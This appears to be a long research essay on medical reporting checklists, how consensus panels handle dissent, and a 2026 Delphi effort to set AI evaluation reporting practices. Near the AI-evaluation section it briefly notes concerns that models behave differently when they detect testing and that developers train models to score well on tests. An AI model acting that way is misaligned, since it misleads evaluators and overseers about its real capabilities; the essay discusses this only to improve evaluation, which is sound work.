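The published reports of the same trials, mostly by experienced researchers in leading journals, scored about 5.4. So students who had never worked on these trials wrote more complete descriptions in an afternoon. But the assessors looked for much the same details that the tool had prompted students to include, and they knew which texts came from the published articles. No one measured whether the fuller versions were pleasant to read, and readability had been the problem with *JAMA*'s experiment in the 1990s.

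The students were also doing a supervised exercise, and similar tools have had disappointing results with real authors. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016) describes a trial at journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not ask for a completed checklist. Authors revising a manuscript used a website that combined CONSORT with the extensions relevant to their study into one customized list. Their papers were no more complete overall than those of authors who had only a tool for drawing the flow diagram.

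That tool came late in the process, like the request at *PLOS ONE*. The most recent trial, published in March 2025, tested help given earlier. EQUATOR's British centre had found that authors who received a checklist immediately before submission made few significant additions to their papers. Researchers then gave some authors article templates that included the checklist items for their type of study. The trial, reported in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates…*, did not show that the templates improved reporting. Templates may still be useful, but this finding makes the students' results seem a weaker guide to what working researchers would do.

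### Having someone check the manuscript

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a second trial at *Medicina Clínica*, which randomized 92 papers that the journal considered suitable for publication. All received ordinary peer review, and 51 also received an extra review from someone who looked for missing checklist items. Assessors judged that 43% of the papers with an extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others. On the main measure, a five-point scale of overall quality, the extra review added an estimated 0.25 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.54, so chance could explain the difference.

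Later writers have described this result differently. Speich and colleagues called the effect of expert checking strong, based on this trial and one other. The team behind the other trial called the effect in this one slightly positive and smaller than its researchers had expected. *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), called it "moderate". "Moderate but uncertain" seems about right. EASE also pointed out that authors struggle to meet high methodological standards so late in their research. A reviewer can get them to describe how they randomized patients, but by then it is too late to redo randomization that was done badly.

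The other trial gives the clearest result in favour of enforcement. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) randomized 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked eight important items and wrote to the authors, through the editor, about exactly what was missing. The letters included examples of good reporting from CONSORT's explanation paper.

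All the authors in this trial had already submitted a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before peer review their manuscripts adequately reported only about 4.6 of the eight items on average. The trial therefore tested the effect of having someone specifically check the checklist, beyond requiring authors to submit it, which is very close to the difference between enforcement and endorsement.

After revision, the checked manuscripts reported 7.0 items on average and the unchecked ones 5.7. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine checked manuscripts that authors revised reached the maximum score. Only one of the nine unchecked manuscripts had the maximum score, and it had that score before revision.

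The trial was very small, and the journal rejected three manuscripts from each group before revision, so the researchers had to assume scores for these six. They gave high scores to rejected manuscripts that had started with low ones, on the grounds that rejecting a badly reported paper is a kind of editorial success. This choice is debatable, but leaving out the rejected manuscripts made the estimated effect larger, at 1.75 items. The effect disappeared only under the extreme assumption that the three rejected manuscripts in the checked group would not have improved at all and the three in the other group would have become perfect.

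Each check took 87 minutes on average, which Blanco and colleagues call a barrier to wider use, but the total workload may be smaller than that suggests. Of the trial reports the team screened during about five months of recruitment, *BMJ Open* sent 28 to peer reviewers. Checking all 28 would have taken about 41 hours, or roughly one week's work for one person. Checking all of CONSORT instead of eight items would take longer.

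A journal might also be able to use less experienced people to check reporting. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) found that early-career researchers with some training and an online CONSORT tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than journals' usual process did. The study did not test whether authors then fixed the problems these researchers found.

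A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), combined the two trials from *Medicina Clínica*, with 152 manuscripts in all, and found no clear effect of using a checklist. This need not contradict the results above, because the meta-analysis pooled the 2007 trial's suggestion to ordinary reviewers with the 2011 trial's separate review. If a suggestion does almost nothing and a separate review has some effect, averaging the two hides the difference that matters most here.

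### What happened when outsiders did the checking

The COMPare project, run from Oxford by the doctor Ben Goldacre and his colleagues, tested how journals respond when others point out that they have broken rules they endorse. It focused on trials in which researchers dropped outcomes they had planned to report, or added new ones, without telling readers. CONSORT allows such changes as long as researchers disclose them.

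Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, monitored five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. They compared each new trial report with the trial's protocol or registry entry and found problems that called for a correction in 58 of 67 trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites an early count of 354 planned outcomes missing from the 67 reports and 357 new outcomes added without explanation, an average of more than five of each per trial.

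The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months. Some journals published every letter, and others published none. Editors' replies showed that many of them misunderstood what CONSORT requires, even though their journals publicly supported it.

Trial authors also replied, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed their replies in a companion paper. Some authors thought it acceptable to choose outcomes after a trial had begun. Others argued that readers should trust researchers instead of holding them to a checklist, and others attacked the project's members personally.

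Some of those who replied disputed the team's judgements, and the project had no control group, so it can't show what effect the letters had on later papers. The five journals also don't represent the hundreds that endorse CONSORT. But they were among the richest and most prestigious medical journals in the world, with professional editors and statistical advisers, so if endorsement alone were enough anywhere, it should have been enough at these journals.

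### Setting the two kinds of evidence side by side

In the Cochrane review, reports in endorsing journals were 60% to 80% more likely to describe some crucial details of a trial, but in the randomized trials, sending people a checklist or a reminder did very little. The two results probably differ partly because endorsing journals attracted better papers to begin with.

But the randomized trials also tested only additional enforcement. Nobody has compared reporting with CONSORT to reporting in a world without it. Researchers in the control groups had worked with these checklists throughout their careers, and many were writing for journals that already recommended or required one. If CONSORT gradually changed what supervisors teach and what readers expect, both groups would have benefited, and a trial lasting a year or two would not detect it. The checklists may therefore account for some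 of the improvement since the 1980s, though nobody can say how much. The trials show more reliably that another request, by email or with another form, adds little.

The two kinds of evidence agree better about enforcement. When leading medical journals introduced a CONSORT checklist for abstracts, reporting improved immediately at those that actively enforced it, according to a study that Barnes and colleagues cite. The researchers tracked abstracts month by month, which is more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison because few other causes would take effect just as the policy did. Blanco and colleagues mention a dental journal where reporting improved markedly once editors began checking, and Hair and colleagues cite improvements at *Nature* journals that required authors to complete a checklist when they first revised a paper.

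Still, the randomized evidence for checking comes from only 116 manuscripts in two trials. Erik Cobo was an author of both trials and one of the two people who scored the manuscripts in the second. He did not know which group each manuscript belonged to, but a larger trial by an unconnected team would be useful.

Only a few of the features that CONSORT's developers credit for its success have been even roughly tested. The examples in the explanation paper have the most support, since both the students' writing tool and the letters at *BMJ Open* used them. However, both also contained exact instructions on what to include, so it isn't clear how much the examples contributed, and the 2025 trial of templates found no reliable benefit.

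The evidence for short lists is mixed. Hair and colleagues concluded that checklists should generally have fewer items, and the successful check at *BMJ Open* covered only eight. But the reminders to peer reviewers covered only ten and failed, so a short list is not enough if nobody is responsible for acting on it. The website that combined checklist extensions for authors made no difference overall. None of these trials tested a standing committee, simultaneous publication, the evidence behind the items or involving editors in writing a checklist, though COMPare suggests that editors can support a checklist without understanding it.

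The developers' list of features omits enforcement, which has the best experimental support. This makes some sense, because developers can decide how long a checklist is and whether it includes examples, but they can't make a journal hire someone to check compliance.

An AI developer that fills in its own checklist and publishes it with a model report would be in much the same position as researchers submitting to *PLOS ONE*. It might complete the checklist and still leave information out of the report. The report would probably be better if someone outside the evaluation team, whether or not they worked for the developer, compared it with the checklist and asked for what was missing. Checking might achieve more in AI than in medicine. A doctor can't conceal the assignments in a trial after it has been run, but an evaluation team can look up the prompt and the number of attempts if it kept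 its logs, and can often rerun the test if it didn't.

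## How panels dealt with dissent: five case histories

Panels that make recommendations to doctors or the public split more often than panels that write reporting checklists, whose members rarely resign over disagreements. When a panel splits, it has to decide what to publish about the disagreement.

### Mammograms for women in their forties

By the 1990s, trials had shown that regular mammograms (breast X-rays) reduce deaths from breast cancer among women over 50. The evidence for women in their forties was weaker, and in 1993 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) stopped recommending mammograms for them. New Swedish data led the NCI's director, Richard Klausner, to ask for an NIH consensus conference, which took place in January 1997.

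The panel heard 32 experts before an audience of 1,100, according to NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997). It finished its draft at 3:15 a.m., and the chairman, Leon Gordis, read it aloud at nine. The panel concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself with good information. The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997) describes people queuing about ten deep at the microphones before Gordis had finished. One radiologist said the document would be "fraudulent" unless the panel corrected it. Klausner then told reporters that he disagreed with how the panel had weighed the evidence.

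CancerNetwork's *NIH Consensus Development Statement Sparks Rancor* describes the panel's draft as unanimous. But two panel members, the radiologist Daniel Sullivan and the breast surgeon Jeanne Petrek, had said at the conference that they favoured annual mammograms for most or all women in their forties. Petrek resigned within two weeks, complaining that the draft was one-sided and that her suggestions had not improved it. Sullivan stayed and wrote a minority report of about four pages with Ruthann Zern, an obstetrician. NIH printed it after the majority's statement.

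The two sides had almost the same estimate of the benefit. The majority put it at 16% fewer deaths from breast cancer after ten or more years, with a confidence interval from 2% to 28%, and the minority put it at 17%. The majority suspected that some of the benefit came from mammograms the women had after turning 50, and gave more weight to harms such as false alarms. The two sides also disagreed about ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells in the milk ducts that may become invasive. The majority worried that finding these cells would lead to unnecessary treatment, while the minority considered finding them one of the purposes of screening. Readers of only the majority's statement might have thought the dissenters were relying on different trials.

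The final statement lists 12 panel members, two of whom disagreed. The panel had 13 members in January, so including Petrek, three of 13 would have disagreed. NIH regarded controversy as a major reason to hold a conference, yet only two of its previous 102 conferences had ended without full agreement. This fits Solomon's claim that the conferences usually came after researchers had settled the question, though panels writing overnight may also have smoothed over some disagreements.

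Senators intervened before the statement was final. The Cancer Letter's *Senate To NCI* (1997) reports that on 4 February the Senate voted 98–0 for a non-binding resolution urging NCI's advisory board to consider recommending screening. During the debate, the resolution's sponsor, Olympia Snowe, predicted that a strong vote would lead the board to "rescind the statement", although the board had not written it (Congressional Record, 1997). At a hearing the next day, senators complained of a "mixed message", and Klausner told them that a 15% reduction would save more than 1,600 of the women diagnosed that year. The panel had expressed a similar reduction as one life extended for every 2,500 women screened regularly, which sounds much smaller.

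In March the board voted 17–1 to recommend a mammogram every one to two years. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Faced Pressure From Congress, HHS, White House, On Mammography Statement* (1997) describes officials pressing for annual mammograms, the American Cancer Society's position. Board members said they had decided on the evidence, and they did resist the pressure for annual screening, though one felt that public pressure had rushed them. According to other members, the lone opponent, Kay Dickersin, objected because the board had moved the recommendation ahead of the passage on uncertainty, a reason the vote count does not show.

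The argument continued after the conference. The Cancer Letter's *Five decades of controversy over mammography for younger women* traces the dispute from 1977 through further fights in Congress over guidelines from 2009 and 2015. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40.

### A missing name on the sepsis guideline

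Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. American and European critical care societies run the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes an international guideline on treating sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Rhodes, Evans et al., 2017) presents the 2016 edition, for which 55 experts from 25 organizations agreed on 93 statements using GRADE. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) had sponsored the previous edition and had a delegate on the writing team for this one.

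The dispute was mostly about antibiotics. The committee strongly recommended giving them within an hour to anyone with suspected sepsis. IDSA pointed to research in which up to 40% of patients admitted to intensive care with a diagnosis of sepsis had no infection. If that is right, doctors who follow the rule will rush antibiotics to patients who can't benefit from them. IDSA thought this risk was worth taking when a patient was in shock, but wanted doctors to examine less severely ill patients more carefully first.

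Winslow (2018), one of the IDSA group, adds in *Why IDSA Did Not Support the Surviving Sepsis Campaign* that the guideline left unclear when the hour begins and relied on a "largely discredited" study for its advice on combining antibiotics. By his account, the society reluctantly withdrew because the committee did not accept its delegate's objections. Henry Masur, a member of IDSA's sepsis task force, gave a more practical reason in Contagion's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines Not Endorsed by IDSA* (2017), saying that the other societies had deadlines and the two sides couldn't agree in time.

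The guideline lists 31 endorsing organizations, and IDSA is not among them. The guideline came out in January 2017 and IDSA published its explanation in November, so for ten months readers would have had to notice the missing name and guess the reason. They might have guessed wrong, because Masur said that IDSA agreed with most of the science. The European society for infectious diseases endorsed the guideline, so the disagreement was not simply between infection specialists and intensive care doctors.

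The 2021 edition moved closer to IDSA's position. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *Stratifying Antibiotic Timing According Surviving Sepsis Campaign Seems Reasonable*, it kept the one-hour limit for patients who are in shock or very probably infected but allowed three hours for patients without shock whose infection is only possible. Relias Media's *Surviving Sepsis 2021 Update* calls this edition a big improvement, partly because it points out where the evidence is uncertain. There is now a 2026 edition, and *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* notes continuing complaints that much of the advice rests on weak evidence.

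### An 11–3 vote on red meat

In autumn 2019 a group called NutriRECS published advice on eating meat in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Its panel had 14 people from seven countries, including three members of the public. Most research on meat and long-term disease is observational, which counts as weaker evidence under GRADE. The panel thought that eating less meat might slightly reduce the risk of cancer and heart disease, and that most meat eaters would not change their diet for such a small and uncertain benefit. Eleven members voted to suggest that adults continue to eat as much red and processed meat as they already did, and three voted for a weak recommendation to eat less.

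The panel was less divided than the 11–3 vote suggests, because members on both sides wanted only a weak recommendation. The vote count alone doesn't show why they disagreed. The three dissenters might have trusted the observational studies more, or thought that people would willingly eat less bacon for a small benefit.

The strongest opposition came from outside the panel. The True Health Initiative, a group of nutrition and health experts, asked the journal to hold the papers back, but the journal published them anyway. Researchers at Harvard's school of public health published a rebuttal, arguing in part that GRADE suits drug trials better than diet studies, because researchers can't randomly assign people to eat red meat for decades. Critics also questioned the lead author's links to the food industry. The World Cancer Research Fund continued to advise people to limit red meat.

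The vote would have been different if the Harvard researchers had been on the panel, because a published vote measures opinion among the people the organizers chose. The NutriRECS organizers also settled much of the argument in advance by choosing to use GRADE.

### Resignations over exercise therapy

People with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) have long-lasting exhaustion that typically gets worse after exertion. In 2007 NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity in fixed steps. Many patients said the therapy made them worse.

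A new committee, which included patients, rated the evidence for the therapy as low or very low quality. Patients in the trials knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms, and some trials admitted people who might not have had the characteristic worsening after exertion. The committee's November 2020 draft told doctors not to offer the therapy.

NICE planned to publish the final guideline on 18 August 2021. Early that month the *BMJ* reported that four members had left the committee, and on 17 August NICE postponed publication because of objections to the text. In October it invited patient groups, medical royal colleges and others to a round table with an independent chair, Carol Black. It published the guideline 11 days later and kept the recommendation against graded exercise.

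Leaders of several medical colleges then argued in a joint statement that the personalized exercise programmes patients were receiving differed from the therapy NICE had described, and should continue. In 2023 Peter White and about 50 other researchers and clinicians published a paper listing what they considered eight faults in NICE's review. Peter Barry, who had chaired the committee, and three colleagues defended the review in the same journal in 2024.

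The resignations showed that something was wrong, but their number doesn't show how many members left because of the exercise recommendation. The resignations also made it easier for the remaining members to agree. The final guideline explains the committee's reasoning at length but reports no vote, so readers can't tell how divided the committee was before or after the members left. Opponents got a hearing at the round table, but only after the committee had finished its work.

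### Percentages from a COVID-19 panel

In November 2022 *Nature* published *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat*, by Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues. Their panel of 386 people from 112 countries and territories produced 41 statements and 57 recommendations. The researchers reported the level of agreement and disagreement for each. Six of the recommendations had more than 5% disagreement.

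Unlike most consensus documents, this study lets readers see which items had the weakest support. But when 5% of the 386 panellists object to an item, that is about 19 people, and the percentages don't show what they objected to or whether the same people objected each time. Since Delphi panellists vote anonymously, readers can't ask them. Adding "agree" and "somewhat agree" together can also make support look firmer than it is. An item that 95% accept fully and 2% accept with reservations gets the same 97% as one that splits 50% and 47%.

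The researchers also gathered endorsements from 184 organizations. Organizations that read the document and declined to endorse it aren't listed anywhere, so the share that endorsed it is unknown.

In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (2024), Kasper Kepp, John Ioannidis and colleagues objected to the choice of panellists. They found that at least 35% of the study's core group had campaigned for eliminating the virus, a policy that many other experts considered impossible by then. Ioannidis had been a prominent critic of lockdowns, so this was not a neutral audit. But if the organizers did invite too few opponents of elimination, low disagreement on the panel would be weak evidence of low disagreement among experts.

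### What each device tells a reader

| Device | What a reader learns | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Minority report | Which claims the two sides dispute, and why | Objections from members who left or didn't want to sign |
| Published vote | How many members disagreed | Their reasons, and the views of people the organizers never invited |
| Refusal to endorse | An organization found part of the document unacceptable | Which part, and how much of the rest it supports |
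| Resignation | A member thought the result or the process was bad enough to leave | The reason, and how split the panel would have been if the member had stayed |
| Rival statement | The full case against the document | How many experts support each side |

WHO's steroid panel combined the first two approaches by printing its vote along with both sides' reasons. This took only a few paragraphs, and it seems better than how any panel in these five cases handled dissent.

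A refusal to endorse deserves more attention when only a few organizations matter. IDSA's absence was easy to miss among 31 endorsements, but a document on AI evaluation would lose much of its practical value if one of the largest developers refused to support it. The organizers could list every organization that took part and then declined to endorse the document, with a sentence from each explaining why.

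### Whether a panel should want agreement

Solomon's doubts about the NIH conferences follow from her more general view, argued in *Social Empiricism* (2001), that scientists needn't aim for consensus at all. When rival theories each explain something that the others can't, she thinks researchers should divide their effort among them, because a community that agrees too early stops working on ideas that may turn out to be right. For example, geologists disagreed for decades about whether continents move, and each side had observations that the other struggled to explain. In a later paper on groupthink, Solomon adds that discussion can lead people to keep quiet about what they know, so a group may base its decision on less information than its members have between them.

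Her argument works best for research. A doctor with a 45-year-old patient needs advice now, even if the trials are inconclusive. Frederick Li, who helped lead the NCI board's work on mammography, told The Cancer Letter that he found other people's views easier to understand once he saw that the board was making "a judgment regarding public policy" as well as a scientific one. People who disagree about the data can still accept a common recommendation, but if Solomon is right, they shouldn't present it as agreement about the data.

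John Beatty and Alfred Moore defend a version of this compromise in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They think demanding unanimity is harmful because it gives scientists a reason to hide their disagreements. A group's authority should come from the quality of its deliberation, which a stubborn minority improves by forcing the majority to answer objections. In what Beatty and Moore call "deliberative acceptance", all members agree to let a position stand as the group's, including those who still think it is wrong. An outsider who can't assess the arguments can at least ask whether the dissenters accept that the group heard them properly. If they do, the position is more credible than a unanimous one that nobody seriously challenged.

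The sepsis guideline does poorly on this test, since IDSA's representatives felt the committee had run out of time for them. The mammography statement has a mixed result, because Sullivan and Zern made their case in print but Petrek left believing her comments had changed nothing. However, the test relies on dissenters to judge fairly whether the group heard them, and people who lose an argument often feel ignored. Organizers could also pass it by inviting only mild opponents.

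The main argument for hiding dissent is that people who benefit from inaction will exploit it. A tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), describe how a few scientists helped industries exaggerate disagreement about smoking and later climate change. The risk is probably real, because Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in a 2014 survey experiment that even modest scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply that nobody can reliably identify harmful dissent in advance, so attempts to suppress it will also suppress useful criticism.

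The five cases give little reason to think that hiding dissent would have helped. The Senate rejected the mammography panel's conclusion several weeks before the minority report existed, when only the supposedly unanimous draft had been published. IDSA published its own objections when the sepsis guideline didn't include them. It is probably better to print the majority's answer beside each objection, because anyone who quotes the objection can then expect an opponent to quote the answer.

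### Panels that leave no record

All five disputes are well known because somebody complained in public. The hundred or so earlier NIH conferences that ended in full agreement left no comparable record. Their members may all have agreed, or some may have been tired or given way to a more senior colleague. These case histories therefore can't show how often a minority report or a published vote works well. They are also weak evidence about causes. The sepsis authors relaxed their one-hour rule after IDSA objected, but they also had four more years of research to consider.

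Organizers could learn more by sending every panel member, including anyone who resigned, an anonymous questionnaire a month or two after publication. Members would say whether they agree with each recommendation as printed and whether the panel considered their objections properly. Comparing their answers with the published votes would give a first estimate of how much disagreement goes unrecorded on panels with little open dissent.

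## Attempts to write consensus documents for AI evaluation

Medical researchers have several times extended an existing checklist to cover AI, which is the most direct way to borrow medicine's consensus process. In 2020 Liu and colleagues published CONSORT-AI, for randomized trials of medical AI. They drew up 29 candidate items from the literature and expert advice, and 103 people rated them in a two-stage Delphi survey. Thirty-one people then settled the list at a two-day meeting, and 34 tried it out. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT. For example, authors should state which version of the AI system they tested and how clinicians used its output.

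Two more lists appeared in 2025. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that use large language models in health care. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and authors answer only the items that fit their kind of study. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, in which researchers compare an AI system's answers with those of a trusted test. More than 240 people helped develop its 40 items.

### Why the clinical checklists don't cover general model testing

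These checklists are for AI systems that do a medical job. When a study tests software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, readers want to know which patients the researchers tested it on, how they confirmed who had a tumour, and whether the patients resemble those in an ordinary hospital. STARD-AI suits these questions well.

A developer reporting a general benchmark score has no patients to describe. The benchmark's answer key is a rough counterpart to the trusted test, but the model often has no single intended use. People may use the same model to write software, summarize contracts and ask about a rash, so it is hard to say what population the benchmark questions should represent. Some evaluations also test for abilities that the developer hopes nobody will use, such as helping someone make a weapon. Testers then need to report how hard they tried to get the model to show the ability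 and whether they had switched off its safeguards, details that a checklist for hospital software has little reason to include.

Even within medicine, a checklist can be a poor fit for some studies. CONSORT-AI is not much help to researchers testing software that extracts facts from doctors' notes, because they are comparing pieces of text and not treating anyone. Medical groups have usually dealt with such gaps by writing another checklist.

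### Trials in which people use AI

Human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task, can follow CONSORT almost unchanged. When researchers randomly assign who gets the AI system, the study is a randomized trial and can go wrong in most of the same ways as a drug trial. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives separate suggestions for uplift studies and for benchmarks.

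Suppose researchers ask 200 volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure, half with a model and the internet and half with only the internet. The person enrolling volunteers could steer the more capable ones into the AI group, so the researchers should conceal the assignments from that person. The volunteers will know whether they have a model, but the graders don't need to.

Dropouts and non-users matter too. Suppose only 60 of the 100 people in the AI group open the model, and 30 of them succeed. Of the 40 who don't open it, eight succeed. In the other group, 20 of 100 succeed.

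- everyone assigned the model, compared with everyone who wasn't: 38% against 20%
- only those who used the model, compared with everyone who wasn't assigned it: 50% against 20%

The first comparison keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. The 50% figure could be misleading because the people who opened the model may already have been more motivated. But if the study is about misuse, the 38% figure may understate the danger, because a determined attacker would certainly open the model. CONSORT already requires authors to say which participants each analysis includes, so a reader could see both figures and know what each one means.

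The researchers would have to add details such as the model's version, its tools and safeguards, and any training the volunteers received. They should also report whether anyone in the internet-only group used an AI system anyway, which is harder to prevent than use of an experimental drug. CONSORT-AI covers part of this, and the rest would take a modest extension like the dozens that medical groups have already written.

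### Building a list for everything else

Benchmarks and other tests without human participants needed a new consensus document. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) treats the shortage of such documents as part of a wider problem, which is that AI lacks a way of forming scientific consensus. It argues that policy needs this consensus as well as rigorous evidence, and proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, take on the job of forming it.

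Evals-Consensus, which announced a preregistered Delphi in early 2026, is the attempt closest to the medical model. It sought people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, anyone could nominate themselves. By June the project had released its first guidance, following the Delphi and a public consultation, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). That was very quick compared with the latest revision of CONSORT, which took about five years from the merger of the two groups behind it.

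David Manheim is the project's head of methodology. The show notes to his interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, list the failures the project is concerned with. These include unclear reporting, developers who train their models to do well on a test, benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between models, and models that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

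Like the ACCORD committee, the organizers began with a systematic review and registered its protocol in advance. In June 2025 the reviewers searched Google Scholar and arXiv, a repository of research papers, for guidance on evaluating or auditing AI. They added papers from an AI search tool, from experts and from the references of papers they had already found. They collected 748 records in total and included 52 papers in the review. From these they extracted 730 separate recommendations, warnings and requirements.

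The experts' suggestions strongly influenced what the reviewers read. Only 42 of the 612 papers from arXiv passed an initial screening of titles and abstracts, while all 36 papers that came from experts or references did. This isn't surprising, since experts presumably suggested relevant papers, but it favours work that is already well known in the field, as the reviewers acknowledge. Half of the 52 papers came from the United States, and the reviewers excluded the only Chinese-language paper they considered, partly because they could not read it without a translation tool.

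They then sorted the 730 extracts by subject. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the sorting instructions, and a researcher corrected and substantially edited them. Two reviewers classified each extract, and their agreement was high, with kappa scores between 0.87 and 0.96 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers describe the two classifications as independent. However, under their instructions, reviewers should flag an existing classification only if it seems wrong, not if it is one of several reasonable choices. High agreement would be much easier to reach if the second reviewer could see the first one's answers.

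Reporting and transparency was the most common subject, appearing in 44% of the extracts. Only 5% dealt with monitoring models after release, and 2% with the technical equipment for running tests. The reviewers infer that people in the field see weak evaluations as a failure of disclosure more than of practice. The search terms could also partly explain the result, because they included "guideline", "standard" and "governance", and people who write governance documents tend to be interested in disclosure.

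Thirteen of the papers contained some kind of framework, and seven of these set out what an evaluation needs at each stage. The reviewers compared the seven and drew up 11 categories. After asking experts for comments, they reduced these to five: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance, and reporting. They condensed 730 extracts into 32 candidate practices for the Delphi panel and grouped the practices under these headings.

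Support for these practices in the literature is uneven. All seven frameworks address the initial design of an evaluation, but only one, a guide to benchmark quality called BetterBench, clearly addresses what happens to an evaluation after people start using it. The reviewers say they filled such gaps. That is reasonable if the aim is to give a panel a complete list to consider, but it means that a practice can be on the list without many researchers having recommended it.

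The papers also recommend practices to evaluators but seldom measure whether those practices help. A practice may appear in 20 papers only because each author copied it from an earlier one. Schulz and colleagues could show the CONSORT group that trials with unclear concealment had more favourable results. The review gave the AI panel very little evidence of that kind.

### What the panel was asked to consider

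The candidate list is titled "Evaluation Reporting Checklist", but several of its practices concern how to run an evaluation. These include piloting the evaluation before using it, controlling for contamination (which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions in training), and registering the design publicly before building the test.

CONSORT avoids this mixture. Under it, authors report whether they changed their outcomes after a trial began, so a researcher who did can comply by saying so. But an evaluator who didn't run a pilot can't comply with an instruction to run one. Panellists might also support asking everyone to disclose whether they ran a pilot, but think that small, cheap tests don't need one. They couldn't express that opinion in a single vote on "pilot the evaluation".

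Many of the practices also combine several requests. One is "Note item sourcing, provenance, representativeness, and modality assumptions", where "modality" means whether a test uses text, images or something else. A panellist may think it essential to say where the questions came from but unnecessary to discuss the rest. PRISMA's multi-part items caused similar problems.

The detailed version of the list separates the requests into more than 65 sub-items, compared with CONSORT's 42. Some are quick to answer, such as who built and who ran the evaluation, but others would take real work, such as explaining how many questions the test needs to detect a difference of a given size. One is a statement from the designers of any political or ideological commitments that might have influenced their choices.

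Much of the list covers things that trial reports don't need. If a second AI model graded the answers, the evaluators should identify that model, give its instructions and say how they checked it against independent judgements. They should explain how they counted refusals and answers that their software couldn't read. They should also report the settings they used, not just those they planned to use. With this information, a reader could repeat the calculation behind most published scores, or at least see why it can't be repeated.

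The review did not cover tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks instead of answering questions one at a time. The reviewers thought evaluators had only recently begun to work out good practice for testing agents, but expected most of the list to apply to agent tests anyway. The omission is significant in a 2026 document because developers sell many of their models mainly as agents. Two testers can give an agent the same task and prompt and get different results because one allowed it an hour and the other a day.

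### Two rules for agreement

According to a summary of the results reposted on Digg, the panel had 121 participants in four groups, voted over two rounds, and agreed on 27 of the 32 practices. Dividing the panel into groups was a good idea. Medical panels often report one percentage for everybody, which can hide that nearly all the opposition came from one profession.

Suppose the 121 participants were 60 academics, 30 auditors, 20 people from government institutes and 11 from AI labs. If 51 academics, 24 auditors, 15 government staff and three lab staff supported a practice, overall support would be 77% (93 of 121). That would look like broad agreement, even though only 27% of the lab staff supported the practice and the labs would have to do most of the work.

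As the summary describes them, the project had two rules. Under one, a practice needs the support of at least 50% of every group. Under the other, it needs more than 70% support in at least two groups. It makes a great difference whether a practice has to satisfy both. Here are three invented practices, with the level of support in each of the four groups:

- **Publish the prompts:** 90%, 85%, 60% and 55%. This satisfies both rules.
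- **Publish the test questions:** 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%. This satisfies only the 70% rule, because most people in two of the groups don't support it.
- **Publish the cost of the test:** 65% in every group. This satisfies only the 50% rule, although no group is against it.

If a practice has to satisfy both rules, only publishing the prompts passes. If either rule is enough, all three practices pass, and the project would announce agreement on publishing test questions even though two of the four groups mostly don't want to. Requiring both is the more sensible interpretation, since the 50% rule would otherwise protect nobody. The figure of 27 is worth checking against the registered protocol before it is relied on.

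Even with both rules, the standard isn't especially high. A practice could pass with slightly over 70% support in two groups and exactly 50% in the others, which would be about 60% of the panel if the groups were the same size. The ACCORD committee and the organizers of the surgical AI panel both required 80%, so "27 of 32" isn't directly comparable to their results.

The 50% rule is stricter than ACCORD's in another respect. Suppose four groups of equal size vote on a practice, and three support it at 95% and one at 45%. Overall support is 82.5%, which would be enough for ACCORD, but the practice fails because one group falls just short of half. The rule in effect gives every group a veto. This makes sense if the aim is coordination, because labs probably won't use a practice that most of them reject. It makes less sense if the vote is meant to be evidence that a practice improves evaluations,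 since the group that would bear the burden is not necessarily the best judge of the benefit.

When a group is small, one person can also decide whether the veto applies. If ten people represent the labs, five supporters are enough to prevent a veto and four are not. If several of the ten work for the same company, they may not be voting independently. It therefore helps to know how many people are in each group, how many different employers they have, and how many people dropped out after the first round.

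The guidance came with a public statement signed by individuals and organizations around the world. The June digest describes the signatures as evidence of support from several sectors. They are weaker evidence than the Delphi votes, because someone can sign a statement in favour of shared practices while disliking several of them. A list of signatories also omits people who read the document and declined to sign, as was true of the endorsements that Lazarus and colleagues collected for their COVID-19 statement.

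### Where labs, auditors and governments have reason to disagree

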